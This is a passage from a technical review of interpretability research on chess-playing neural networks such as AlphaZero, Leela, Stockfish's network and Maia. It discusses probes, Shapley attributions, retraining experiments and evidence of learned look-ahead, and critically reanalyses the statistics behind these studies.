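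Each of these values is an average over many boards and can hide a large spread. In Spinnato's simplest example, White has two rooks against a queen and the position is equal. He gives the engine's winning chances for every combination of pieces, so readers can see how much one of the rooks adds to each.

| Other pieces besides the kings | White's chance without the rook | With the rook | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
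| None | 50.0% | 98.3% | 48 points |
| White's other rook | 98.0% | 99.7% | 2 points |
| Black's queen | 1.7% | 27.7% | 26 points |
| Both | 28.3% | 50.0% | 22 points |

The Shapley formula gives the first and last rows a weight of one third each and the middle rows one sixth each, which produces the 0.28 that Spinnato reports. The gain in the second row is only 2 points mostly because White is already winning. But undoing the Lichess conversion still leaves gains of roughly 1,100, 520, 840 and 250 centipawns, so the bounded scale explains only part of the differences.

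Spinnato chose these positions to illustrate themes, so they don't show how often pieces interact this strongly. They also tend to have few pieces, since he puts the practical limit at about 14 besides the kings. The scores come from searches, so some of the differences between pieces may be tactics the search found. Removing pieces also changes what the method measures. The trapped rook's 0.32, for example, averages over boards where some of the pawns trapping it are gone, so it probably overstates the rook's worth in the actual position.

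### Fitted models that come close

No published study seems to have used one fixed list of human concepts to predict Leela's or Stockfish's scores with both a weighted sum and models that let the concepts interact, such as trees or a small network. Nor does any study seem to have applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, to such a list. So nobody knows how much of the unexplained half of the Stockfish network's evaluation would remain unexplained if the thirteen terms could interact.

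*Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* fits decision trees, a flexible type of model that can express interactions, to features written by language models. But the language models invented the features as they went along, so the results don't show what a fixed list of Stockfish's terms could achieve.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* puts the interactions inside yes/no patterns, which are again written by language models, and then adds the patterns up. For example, one pattern by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can hold in more than one way, one of which requires both queens still on the board, no bishops on either side, at least two friendly knights and advanced pawns near the enemy king. Patterns that combine several ideas like this make up 19 of the 20 by Anthropic's Fable 5 and 37 of the 44 by GPT-5.5, while 20 of the 30 by Anthropic's Opus 5 each express a single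 idea. The study scored patterns by how well they separated good from bad continuations that the language model had not seen. Fable 5's patterns averaged 0.296, Opus 5's 0.291 and GPT-5.5's 0.254. Compound patterns had no clear advantage, but the language models also differ in other ways, so a fair test would have one model write both kinds.

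## Reading concepts from the activations with linear and nonlinear probes

A surrogate model combines labels computed by Stockfish's code, so it can closely match the network's value estimate even if the network computes that value in some other way. A probe uses information from inside the network, predicting a concept label from the activations of one layer. The strongest results come from AlphaZero and from Stockfish's own network, and they support somewhat different conclusions about how far to trust a simple probe.

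### Sparse probes at twenty layers

McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept, layer and training checkpoint. For a numerical label c, the probe predicts a weighted sum of the layer's 16,384 activations z plus a constant b, and the fitting minimises

(1/N) Σ (w·z + b − c)² + λ Σ|wᵢ| + λ|b|

The first sum runs over the N positions used for fitting. For yes/no labels, the probe first converts the weighted sum to a probability.

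The penalty λ limits overfitting, which is a risk because the probe has 16,384 weights and only 100,000 positions to fit them to. Without it, a least-squares probe would reach an R² of about 0.16 on labels that are pure noise, and would score below zero on new positions. This kind of penalty, called L1, grows with the absolute size of every weight, so most weights end up at exactly zero and the probe uses only a small part of the layer. McGrath and colleagues scored the probes on separate positions, using R² for numerical labels and twice the accuracy minus 1 for yes/no labels, where guessing scores 0 and 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

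They also ran the same kind of probe on the raw input, on a network with random weights, and with random labels. The raw-input probe measures how much a probe can find without the network. The random-network probe measures how much comes from spreading the input over thousands of numbers. Probes trained on random labels scored zero everywhere, so the original probes weren't fitting noise.

When R² rises from one layer to the next, the concept has become easier to read from the activations. The network can't have added information about the position, because each layer works only from the one before. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an image, which contains the same information after encryption but is much harder for a person to understand.

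For most concepts, the probes' R² stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. After that, it rose quickly across the first layers. McGrath and colleagues report in the journal article that it typically levelled off after layer 10, and they conclude that the later layers either choose moves or compute things outside their list of concepts.

Hammersborg and Strümke ran their replication on Leela's T30 networks, which share AlphaZero's design, at twelve points in training. The networks first learned to represent whether the player is in check, and soon afterwards threats to either queen. The test covered only eight real labels, all of them yes/no, plus one set of random labels, so it leaves out Stockfish's numerical scores, where the AlphaZero results are most interesting.

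### Stockfish's total score

The highest-level label was Stockfish 8's total evaluation. From 64,000 training steps onwards, McGrath and colleagues could predict it from AlphaZero's activations after layer 10 with an R² above 0.75. This is surprisingly high for a network that learned without Stockfish or human games, and it suggests that AlphaZero computes much of what programmers wrote into Stockfish's evaluation.

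The 0.75 measures how well AlphaZero's activations predict Stockfish's score, not how much of AlphaZero's value Stockfish's score explains. Suppose a layer has two independent activations, a and b, with equal variance. If the network's value is a and Stockfish's score is a + b, then a probe can predict the score perfectly from the activations, but the score explains only half of the value's variance.

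Stockfish's total also has no fixed limits, so the size of winning margins strongly affects this R², as it does in the regression on Stockfish's network. The value head reads only layer 20, whereas the probe for the total did best at layer 10.

Material may account for much of the 0.75. It had a Shapley share of 0.57 in Stockfish 14.1's handcrafted score, so if version 8 is similar, a probe that recovered material well and everything else badly could reach most of that figure.

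### Information that the penalty hides

A low R² doesn't always mean that the information is missing, or even that no weighted sum could read it. McGrath and colleagues found that a probe can read either player's piece count from the raw input, but can read the difference between the two counts only in a trained network, and better in deeper layers. Yet subtracting one count's weighted sum from the other's would give a weighted sum for the difference, even at the input.

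This is probably because both counts shrink as the game goes on, so a crude probe that mostly detects how far the game has progressed can predict either one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each count has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95. Their difference then has a variance of 2 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1. If each probe has an R² of 0.95 and their errors are independent, the error in the difference also has a variance of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, so the R² for the difference is 0. Predicting the difference well takes an accurate count of every piece on every square, which requires many weights, and the penalty discourages using many. McGrath and colleagues infer that a trained network stores the material difference compactly in its later layers, where a few weights are enough to read it.

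Results in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) fit this explanation. The study looked for directions in AlphaZero's late layers along which positions with a concept score higher than positions without it. For the versions of Stockfish's bishop term that score one player's bishops, the directions ordered 90% to 100% of the pairs of positions correctly. For White's score minus Black's, they ordered only 40% to 80% correctly, where guessing would get about half. Stockfish adds up these differences in its evaluation, so probes may do worst on the quantities that should matter most for the value.

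The penalty can also lower the scores of concepts that the network spreads over the board. McGrath and colleagues give the example of 64 activations, one per square, each positive if the opponent's queen stands on that square and can be captured. A probe needs 64 weights to read this concept perfectly. A sparse probe might keep only the weights for squares where queens are often captured and miss capturable queens elsewhere. They suspect that this is why many pawn concepts scored badly, since there are usually more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece.

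### Scores that fall in the later layers

For Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance scores, the R² in well-trained networks peaks at an early layer and then drops, sometimes dramatically. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses these quantities for further computation and then discards them, or stores them in a form that a linear probe can't recover.

AlphaZero's network carries information forward unless a later block cancels it. Each block copies the previous layer's activations forward, adds its own result to them, and sets anything negative to zero. Suppose an activation of 3 marks a threat. If the next block adds −5 because the threat is harmless, the activation becomes 0 and the record of the threat is lost, unless another activation also holds it.

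The information can also be present in a form that a linear probe can't read. For example, an activation might be 1 when there is no threat, 0 when there is a threat and the centre is open, and 2 when there is a threat and the centre is closed. If open and closed centres are equally common among the positions with a threat, the best straight line through these points is flat, so a linear probe has an R² of 0. A probe that can compute the distance from 1 has an R² of 1. This encoding would make sense in a network whose evaluation depends on the kind of threat.

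AlphaZero may also come to value threats differently from Stockfish. Probes on its activations predict more specific labels well, such as whether a player can capture the queen, and their accuracy in predicting whether the opponent threatens mate in one rises throughout the network. AlphaZero therefore seems to compute threats in its later layers, even though Stockfish's threats score is harder to predict from those layers.

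The results for material support this explanation too. The difference in piece counts becomes easier to read from the activations with depth, while Stockfish's material score, which also depends on where the pieces stand, becomes harder to read. Stockfish's material score was also a strong predictor of AlphaZero's value in the regression, so its fall in the later layers can't mean that AlphaZero stopped using material. More likely, AlphaZero replaced Stockfish's formula with its own estimate of what the material is worth.

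### How much a probe should be able to compute

McGrath and colleagues kept their probes simple because a powerful one could compute the label itself. But a linear probe can miss concepts that the network uses, because the network's nonlinear layers can use information that a weighted sum can't extract. AlphaZero's value head, for example, has a nonlinear step before its final tanh, so it may use concepts in layer 20 that no linear probe can detect there.

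One way to handle the problem is to compare each probe with a control of the same capacity. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) did this for an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex players know certain patterns of cells that guarantee a connection. For the control, Lovering and colleagues moved every cell to a fixed random place, which keeps the information but destroys the patterns. They then subtracted probe accuracy on the scrambled boards from probe accuracy on the real ones. A probe that was merely good at learning labels would do well on both, so the difference would be small.

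Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the program used the concepts. They built positions in which it would lose unless it answered an attack on the pattern correctly, and by the end of training it passed these tests for all the connecting patterns. Patterns that could win immediately were easiest to read in the last layers, and patterns useful only in the long run were easiest to read in the middle ones. This is another reason to be careful when probe accuracy for a chess concept falls in the late layers, since a concept that matters for planning may peak in the middle of a network that relies on it. But they did not check whether the program misplayed the boards where the probe missed the pattern.

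### Linear and nonlinear probes on Stockfish's network

In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson compared three probes of different strength on the neural network of Stockfish 15.1: a linear probe with a ridge penalty, boosted trees, and a small neural network with hidden layers of 100 and 10 units. They applied all three to the activations of the network's second layer on a million positions from Lichess games. Static facts from the input are still easy to extract after the first layer, and after the second the computation splits among eight sub-networks.

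They first tested the probes on an autoencoder, where they knew the answer. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Theirs compressed a board described by 768 yes/no entries into 32 numbers and reconstructed the entries with 99.7% accuracy. The rebuilt board depends only on those 32 numbers, so any concept a probe can read from the rebuilt board must also be present in the numbers.

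During training, the linear probe's accuracy on the 32 numbers rose, levelled off and then fell, both for "White has a queen" and for "White's queen is on its starting square". Meanwhile, accuracy on the rebuilt board was still rising or had reached 100%. The neural probe's accuracy matched this pattern much better. A linear probe's accuracy on a concept can therefore fall even when all the information about it is still present.

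AlphaZero's late falls could be a case of the same thing, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Pálsson and Björnsson call their test somewhat contrived, and it compresses a whole board into 32 numbers, whereas each of AlphaZero's layers has 16,384. They argue that heavy compression is a reasonable model for Stockfish's small network, which seems right.

### Retraining without a concept

They then measured how much each of six concepts matters for playing strength. For each concept, they removed every position that contained it from the training data and retrained Stockfish's network. Each retrained network played 3,000 games at each of search depths 14, 15 and 16 against a network trained on all the data.

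| Concept missing from the training data | Score against the full network | Elo lost |
|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has the bishop pair | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

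Pálsson and Björnsson designed the last concept to be irrelevant, and removing it did not measurably reduce playing strength. The bishop pair mattered about twice as much as the knight pair, as chess books would suggest.

The losses probably understate how much the concepts matter, because a network can partly infer a concept that is missing from its training data. The network trained without positions where only one side had a queen still valued the queen only about half a pawn less than the other networks did. The 31.6 Elo loss roughly reflects that error, and a network that gave queens no value would lose far more. The losses may also overstate a concept's importance, because removing positions also removes other concepts that tend to occur in them. But each removal took out less than 14% of the data, and the retrained networks' piece values changed mostly as expected. For instance, the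 network trained without one-sided bishop pairs undervalued the second bishop.

Pálsson and Björnsson correlated the Elo losses with three probe measures: accuracy on the normal network, the drop in accuracy after retraining without the concept, and the gain over an untrained network. The table shows the correlations.

| Probe | Accuracy | Drop after retraining | Gain over untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
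| Ridge (linear) | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Boosted trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

They conclude that linear probe accuracy is an unreliable guide to a concept's importance, and they recommend stronger probes combined with retraining where possible. In the comparison that best supports this, the probes read the bishop pair and the knight pair with almost identical accuracy, yet losing the bishop pair concept lowered the network's Elo by twice as much.

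Each correlation is based on six points. Under the usual assumptions, the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.96 for a correlation of 0.69, and from about 0.4 to 0.99 for one of 0.92. The data are therefore too few to establish that the neural probe's 0.73 is better than the ridge probe's 0.69. Pálsson and Björnsson also predicted each concept's Elo loss from a line fitted to the other five. Predictions from ridge accuracy missed by 9.6 Elo on average, and those from neural accuracy by 8.8. Guessing the average loss of the other five would have missed by 10.2, so accuracy alone had almost no predictive value. Predictions from the neural probe's drop after retraining missed by only 3.7 Elo.

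That last figure is impressive but of limited use. The drop and the Elo loss both come from the same retrained network, and anyone with that network can measure the Elo loss directly by playing games. The drop might still be useful for networks that can't be tested by playing games.

For the less important concepts, probes were about as accurate on a network retrained without exposure to the concept as on the normal network. A high score therefore doesn't show that the network learned the concept in training, because the activations still contain the piece placement that defines it.

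### A chess transformer and Chess960

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) probes a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search, taken from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. The probes test for six strategic concepts, such as knight outposts and control of the centre. Experts chose and labelled the positions by hand, so the labels reflect judgement that a written rule may miss, but there are far fewer of them than a rule could generate.

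Lomasov and colleagues probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18 layers. Simple probes identified the concepts with roughly 70% to 85% accuracy in layers 2 and 5, but only 50% to 65% in layer 15, which is close to guessing. They describe the later layers as increasingly alien to human thinking.

The fall in accuracy is probably real, since it appears for most concepts and resembles AlphaZero's late falls for threats and imbalance. But the evidence doesn't justify the word "alien". The autoencoder test shows that a linear probe's accuracy can fall while the information is still present. Also, two of the three probing methods read only the activations for the move under consideration, and the network might store information about the position elsewhere.

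Their third method, a small neural network that read a layer's activations for the whole input, scored 57% to 67% on standard chess, against 77% to 86% for the best linear method. The network could have imitated a linear probe, so its low scores suggest that it had too few positions to learn from. Strong probes are useful only with enough data, and Pálsson and Björnsson had a million positions, while the standard test collection here contains 1,500. A drop in the network's score therefore can't show whether the later layers store the concepts nonlinearly.

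Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start so that players can't rely on memorised openings. They report that probes trained on standard chess lose 10% to 20% of their accuracy on 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept, but their table shows smaller losses. Across the six concepts and three methods, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6, and only four of the 18 falls reached 10 points. As a proportion of the original accuracy, the largest fall is 15%.

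With 40 positions that contain a concept and 40 that don't, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 5 points, so most of the individual falls are hard to tell from chance. Accuracy fell in all 18 comparisons, so some real loss is likely, although the comparisons aren't independent because they share positions. Lomasov and colleagues attribute the loss to memorised patterns, but it could equally come from the probe, which learned to recognise the concept from typical arrangements of pieces in standard chess and was then tested on different ones.

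### Concepts that are present but unused

A more recent experiment tests separately whether a concept can be read from a network's activations and whether the network uses it, without retraining the whole network. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a transformer that predicts which move a human of a given rating would play. Maia-2 is not superhuman, but because the rating is an input, the same weights can imitate a beginner or a strong player in the same position.

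One study selected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting and finds the best move at higher ones. Linear probes for 172 yes/no concepts, mostly about threats, square control and structure, were right about 96% of the time. Accuracy for a given concept typically varied by about half a percentage point across the eleven rating settings. Over the same range, the network chose the best move 14.4% of the time below a rating of 1200 and 89.4% of the time just below 2000. The probes could read the concepts about equally well whether or not the network acted on them.

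This stability is less surprising given that Maia-2 first extracts features of the board without using the rating, and the labels depend only on the board. The probes may largely be reading those features. The result still shows that a concept can be readable from the activations without affecting the move.

Jiao and colleagues then asked whether the low-rating activations could support better moves. They retrained only the network's last layer, which turns 1,024 activations into scores for moves. They trained a separate version for each concept with enough positions. On new positions, the best-move rate at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when the new layer was trained only on the highest-rating activations.

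A retrained last layer is a linear probe with the best move as its label, so the worry about capacity applies to it too. It may have learned to find good moves in a way that Maia-2 never uses. Jiao and colleagues also tested each layer on positions about other concepts, to check whether it had simply improved at chess in general. On those positions, the layers did worse on average than the original network at all but the lowest ratings.

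They also intervened on the activations, as McGrath and colleagues had proposed but not attempted for AlphaZero. Amplifying internal features associated with a concept raised the best-move rate at the lowest ratings to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for randomly chosen features. This is better evidence that the features influence moves than any probe can provide, but it doesn't show that they influence the value estimate.

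The layers a network relies on can also depend on the input. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used Maia-3, a later model of the same kind with eight layers. He switched off each of its 128 attention heads, the units that move information between squares, and recorded how much the score of a chosen move changed. For forks of king and queen, raising the rating setting from 700 to 2500 made the important heads 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper on average, depending on the forking piece. The average depth also shifted for quiet moves and blunders. Litman didn't probe for concepts, but if their readability shifts in the same way, a finding that a concept peaks at a particular layer would hold only for the setting in which it was measured.

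## Static scores, searched scores and tactical knowledge

The regressions on AlphaZero and on Stockfish's network compare each network's output with Stockfish's handcrafted terms for the same position. Programmers wrote those terms for quiet positions, where no capture is pending, but a network has to evaluate any position. Some of the residual (the part of the network's output that the terms fail to predict) therefore probably comes from tactics, which are short forcing sequences of captures, checks and threats. The tactical part is little evidence of concepts that humans lack, since any beginner can see that an undefended queen can be captured.

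### An undefended queen

Stockfish tries moves and replies to some depth, scores the positions at the end, and passes the scores back, assuming each side picks its best move. This alpha-beta search saves time by skipping lines that one of the players would avoid. Before relying on a static score, the engine runs a capture search. The side to move may accept the static score or make a capture, the other side then has the same choice, and the search stops when neither side gains by capturing.

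Suppose White has a king on g1, a queen on e2, a bishop on f3 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on d5, a bishop on f8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is White's move, and White's bishop attacks the undefended black queen. Each side has a queen, a bishop and three pawns, so the material term is 0. The threats term gives White a bonus, but the bonus is much smaller than the value of a queen because an attacked queen can usually move away. The static total is therefore close to level.

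The capture search corrects this in one step. White can accept the static score of about 0 or take the queen with the bishop. Black has nothing to recapture with, so taking the queen leaves White nine pawns ahead by textbook values, and the search returns the larger score, about 9. A network in AlphaZero's style has to account for the capture in a single pass. Its value estimate should be close to +1, because a player who searches will take the queen and win nearly every such game.

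If it were Black's move, the queen could retreat and the game would be roughly level. The material terms are 0 in both versions, and the other terms differ only a little. A surrogate that uses only those terms must give both positions nearly the same value, although the correct values are about 1 and 0. If the two versions are equally common, its best prediction is about 0.5, which is off by 0.5 each time. Letting the terms interact wouldn't help, because none of them encodes that White can win a queen on this move.

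Static terms also err in the other direction. Midway through a queen trade, when White has just taken Black's queen and Black is about to recapture, the material term puts White nine pawns ahead, while a good network's value is near 0.

AlphaZero's search has no separate step for finishing exchanges. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2022) describes how each simulation adds one new position to the tree and scores it with the network. The search uses the network's value even if that position falls halfway through a queen trade. If that value did not account for the recapture, the trade would look like winning a queen until later simulations went one move deeper.

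### The twelve positions

McGrath and colleagues encountered this mismatch when they examined the largest errors of a probe that predicts Stockfish 8's total score from AlphaZero's activations. They used layer 10 of the fully trained network and picked out the test positions whose squared error was at or above the 99.95th percentile, about 15 of 30,000. In 12 of them the probe gave White a better score than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

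The two versions of the paper describe these positions a little differently. In the preprint, White can take the queen "often without requiring an exchange", and the disagreement is largest halfway through a trade of queens. In the journal article by McGrath and colleagues, White can recapture the queen as part of an exchange. When White can take the queen without an exchange, Stockfish's static total is near 0, although White is about to be a queen up. When White is recapturing, the total has White a queen down, although White is about to get even. Either way, the static total is too low for White by about a queen.

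The probe was trained to imitate Stockfish's total but consistently departs from it, probably because layer 10 already contains something like the material balance after the next capture. In most positions this equals the current balance, so a probe limited to a few activations does well by relying on it, but it fails badly in the rare positions where a queen is about to be captured.

These are errors of a probe that predicts Stockfish's total score, not residuals of the value regression, for which McGrath and colleagues describe no outliers.

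The 12 extreme cases also don't show how common the effect is. Suppose Stockfish's total has a standard deviation of three pawns and the probe misses each of the 12 positions by nine pawns. Their squared errors add up to 12 × 81 = 972. With an R² of 0.75, the squared errors over all 30,000 positions add up to 0.25 × 9 × 30,000 = 67,500, so the 12 positions account for 1.4% of the total squared error, and fixing them would barely change R².

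The selection also favours queens. An undefended knight produces an error about a third as large, or a ninth when squared, so knights could be hanging in hundreds of the test positions without any reaching the list. The effect might be rare, or it might account for much of the probe's error. McGrath and colleagues call the queen case "likely to be exceptional" and expect that many errors are simple failures of the probe. However, they found it in the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, without adjusting the cut-off, so they weren't searching for a striking example.

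### Where the tactics come from

McGrath and colleagues offer two reasons why AlphaZero's network looks ahead. First, the policy head is trained to predict the move distribution π that the search produces. Since π reflects the consequences of moves, the policy loss indirectly pushes the network to predict them. Their evidence is that a probe can detect from the activations whether the opponent threatens mate in one, which requires working out the opponent's moves as well as one's own. Second, AlphaZero has no separate capture search. They argue that its simulations run to a fixed depth and can stop halfway through an exchange, so the network has to encode some look-ahead itself. AlphaZero actually fixes the number of simulations, and some lines go much deeper than others, but the argument still holds as long as lines can end partway through an exchange.

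Pálsson and Björnsson dispute the first reason. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* examines positions where Stockfish 14.1's two evaluations favoured opposite sides. In these positions, the network was better at evaluating forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, including threats that take several moves to carry out. Stockfish's network has no policy head, so Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that a network can learn such tactics without learning to predict moves.

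This seems right, but it rests on inspection by hand. Looking only at strong disagreements also selects positions where the handcrafted evaluation does badly by itself, although its programmers designed it to work with search. In a real game the old Stockfish would have found many of these threats by searching, as Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge.

Their result shows that a policy head isn't necessary, though it may still contribute something in AlphaZero. The training labels seem to be the more basic cause. Stockfish's network learned from scores produced by searches of moderate depth, which is why Maharaj and colleagues suggest thinking of it as a "search depth multiplier". If White can win a queen, the search finds the capture and the label is about +9, so a network has to detect the capture statically to fit the label. AlphaZero's value head learned from the results of games in which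 both sides searched, so its labels contain the same information in a noisier form. Neither network's loss directly measures how well its evaluations help the search during play. Stockfish's network learned to recognise threats even though a capture search protects it from positions in mid-exchange.

One could test this by training three versions of the same small network on the same positions. The first would learn static handcrafted scores, the second would learn scores from a search, and the third would learn both the search scores and the search's preferred moves. If search scores make the difference, the first should miss hanging pieces and forks, and the second should do about as well as the third. If the third did clearly better than the second, that would support McGrath and colleagues' first explanation.

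### Future moves inside Leela

The most detailed evidence of look-ahead comes from Leela's policy head. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* examines a 15-layer transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. The study started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that have a single winning first move, then dropped those that a smaller Leela network could solve and those that the full network got wrong, leaving about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4.

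For each puzzle, the study made a small change to the board that altered the full network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. It then ran the full network on the original board, replacing the activations of one square with those from the changed board. At layer 10, replacing the activations of the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) cut the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect of replacing any unrelated square's activations in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

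One attention head in layer 12 often moves information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting this connection to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a bigger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe also identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. The interventions are better evidence of look-ahead than the mate-threat probe on AlphaZero because they change the network's output, while that probe shows only that the information is present.

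Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to longer lines. Probes could still detect the seventh move better than chance, though with low accuracy, and intervening on the fifth move's square affected the output in most types of puzzle. The network also seems to represent alternative lines, because when Cruz disrupted the squares of one good line, the network often switched to another.

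The effect depends on the pattern of moves. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent's reply captures the piece that has just moved, and no single head has much effect when the first two moves go to different squares. The original study also found weaker results in puzzles where the squares differ, and its filtering favoured captures, with the opponent's reply landing on the first move's square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. The best-documented look-ahead in Leela therefore concerns sacrifices and recaptures, where static terms also go wrong.

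This evidence concerns the choice of moves. The value head takes its input from the same shared layers, so it could use the information too, but neither study intervened on the activations and measured the effect on the value. Cruz found that future moves become much harder to decode in the last layer, and suggests that the two heads make little direct use of them. The value head may need only the conclusion, such as that White is winning, and not the moves that lead to it.

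### Winning moves that the last layer discards

The network can look ahead internally without its output reflecting it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* passes the activations of each Leela layer through the final policy head, which gives a move choice for every layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer's choice is the winning move but the full network's isn't. 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles passed a strict filter. They also show signs of look-ahead, since a probe reads the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

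Of the forgotten puzzles, 87% involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead. The study's measurements with Stockfish 8's terms show that early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king, while later layers put more weight on the player's own king safety and on reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, the study altered the activations in the direction that reduces concern for the opponent's threats. With this change made just before the final layer, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 it had solved before. This is good evidence that a preference for safe play suppresses the winning moves. But the altered network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Some of the gain therefore probably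 comes from more aggressive play in general, which suits puzzles full of sacrifices.

The preference for safety is also useful on the whole. The final layer discards some brilliant moves but still makes the network far stronger. In the study's tournament, the full network had a rating of 2268, compared with 1670 when moves were read from the next-to-last layer.

The undefended queen illustrates a weakness in the measurements with Stockfish's terms. They compare a term before and after a single move, so in a queen trade they score the position after the first capture but before the recapture. The study acknowledges that its concept analysis doesn't look beyond one move. The averages may still show a trend across layers, but the size of a change in threats or king safety is hard to interpret when the move is a capture or a sacrifice.

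### Four targets for a regression

How much tactical knowledge the residual contains depends on which score the concepts have to predict. The four obvious candidates differ in how much search the engine does to compute them.

| Target | Where it comes from | What static terms would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw value estimate | One pass through the network | Tactics the network recognises, concepts without a name, the network's errors |
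| Value after tree search | Average of the network's values over the positions searched | More tactics, and fewer of the network's isolated errors |
| Deep alpha-beta score | Evaluation at the end of the best line found | Everything that happens along that line |
| Game result | One finished game | Later play, including both players' mistakes |

The raw value is the right target for studying what the network has learned. The value after tree search describes the complete engine better, but it depends on how long the search runs and which moves it prioritizes. Maharaj and colleagues tested Leela on a corrected version of Plaskett's Puzzle, an endgame problem in which White can force mate in 29 half-moves. Leela searched 60 million positions without finding the mate. Of those positions, 92.4% followed a different first move and 0.36% followed the winning one, partly because the policy head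 had given the winning move a lower probability. The policy head's mistake would carry over into a regression on this searched value.

An alpha-beta score can also change as the search deepens. In the original version of the puzzle, Stockfish 14 at first scored the position 3.62 pawns in Black's favor, but the evaluation reversed when it searched deeper.

If the engine uses the handcrafted evaluation, though, an alpha-beta score equals the sum of Stockfish's terms in the position at the end of the best line. Human concepts therefore explain all of the score when measured in that position, and less when measured in the position where the search began. One could fit Stockfish 8's score at a depth of, say, ten half-moves to its static terms in the position where the search began. The unexplained variance would be entirely due to search, since the calculation uses only named concepts. If this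 fit reached an R² of only 0.70, the explained share of less than 50% that Pálsson and Björnsson report for Stockfish's neural network would be much weaker evidence of unfamiliar chess knowledge.

Game results are the least useful target for measuring what percentage concepts explain, because much of the variance in results can't be predicted. Suppose half of all games are drawn and the two sides win equally often, so the results have a variance of 0.5. If the true expected results have a variance of 0.2, even a perfect forecast has an R² of only 0.40, and concepts that reach 0.30 explain three quarters of the predictable variance. A regression on results is better for showing which concepts go with winning among the players who produced the games, whether or not any network represents those concepts.

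### Playing out the captures first

The simplest way to remove tactics is to fit the surrogate on quiet positions only. One could run Stockfish 8's capture search on each position and keep those where the search changes the static score by less than, say, a tenth of a pawn. Comparing this fit's errors with those on the full collection would show how much unfinished captures contribute to the error. The comparison should use the size of the errors rather than R², because R² depends on the spread of values, which is probably narrower among quiet positions. A capture search overlooks sacrifices that take nothing, such as a knight move that sets up mate, so some sharp positions would be counted as quiet.

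A better method keeps every position and changes the labels. For each position s, follow the capture search to the position s′ where it stops, compute the concept labels there, and use them to predict the network's value at s:

v̂(s) = tanh(w·c(s′) + b)

The material label becomes +9 for White in the example with the undefended queen and 0 in the middle of an even trade. The target and the positions are the same as in the ordinary regression, so the rise in R² measures how much of the residual came from computing the terms too early.

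That rise could be substantial. If a game lasts 80 half-moves and includes six trades of knights or bishops, each leaving one position where a side is temporarily a piece down, those positions make up 7.5% of the total. A surrogate that gives a pawn a weight of 0.2, and so a piece about 0.6, predicts tanh(−0.6), or about −0.54, for the side that is a piece down, although the position is level. The squared error is 0.29, or about 0.022 when averaged over all positions. If the values have a variance of 0.25, this lowers R² by nearly 9 percentage points. The figures are guesses, but McGrath and colleagues sampled from every position of their games, including those between a capture and the recapture. Their value regression and the one by Pálsson and Björnsson both used the terms as they stood in the given position.

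One can also measure how well the network accounts for exchanges, without using concept labels, by comparing its value at s with its value at s′ (switching the sign if the other side is to move). If the two nearly agree, the network's single pass at s has in effect accounted for the captures. If the value at s is well below the value at s′, it accounts for them only partly, and resolved labels would then predict an advantage that the network's output doesn't fully show.

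Forks, promotions and mating attacks would remain in the residual, because a capture search misses most of them. Replacing it with ordinary searches of two, four and eight half-moves would give a series of R² values, and the depth at which they stop rising would indicate how much search the network's evaluation effectively captures. But the labels become less human as the search gets deeper. A strong player can find a fork two moves away and describe the resulting position in Stockfish's terms, but few could do this for a line of twenty half-moves, even though they know all the terms.

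## Concepts that have no human label

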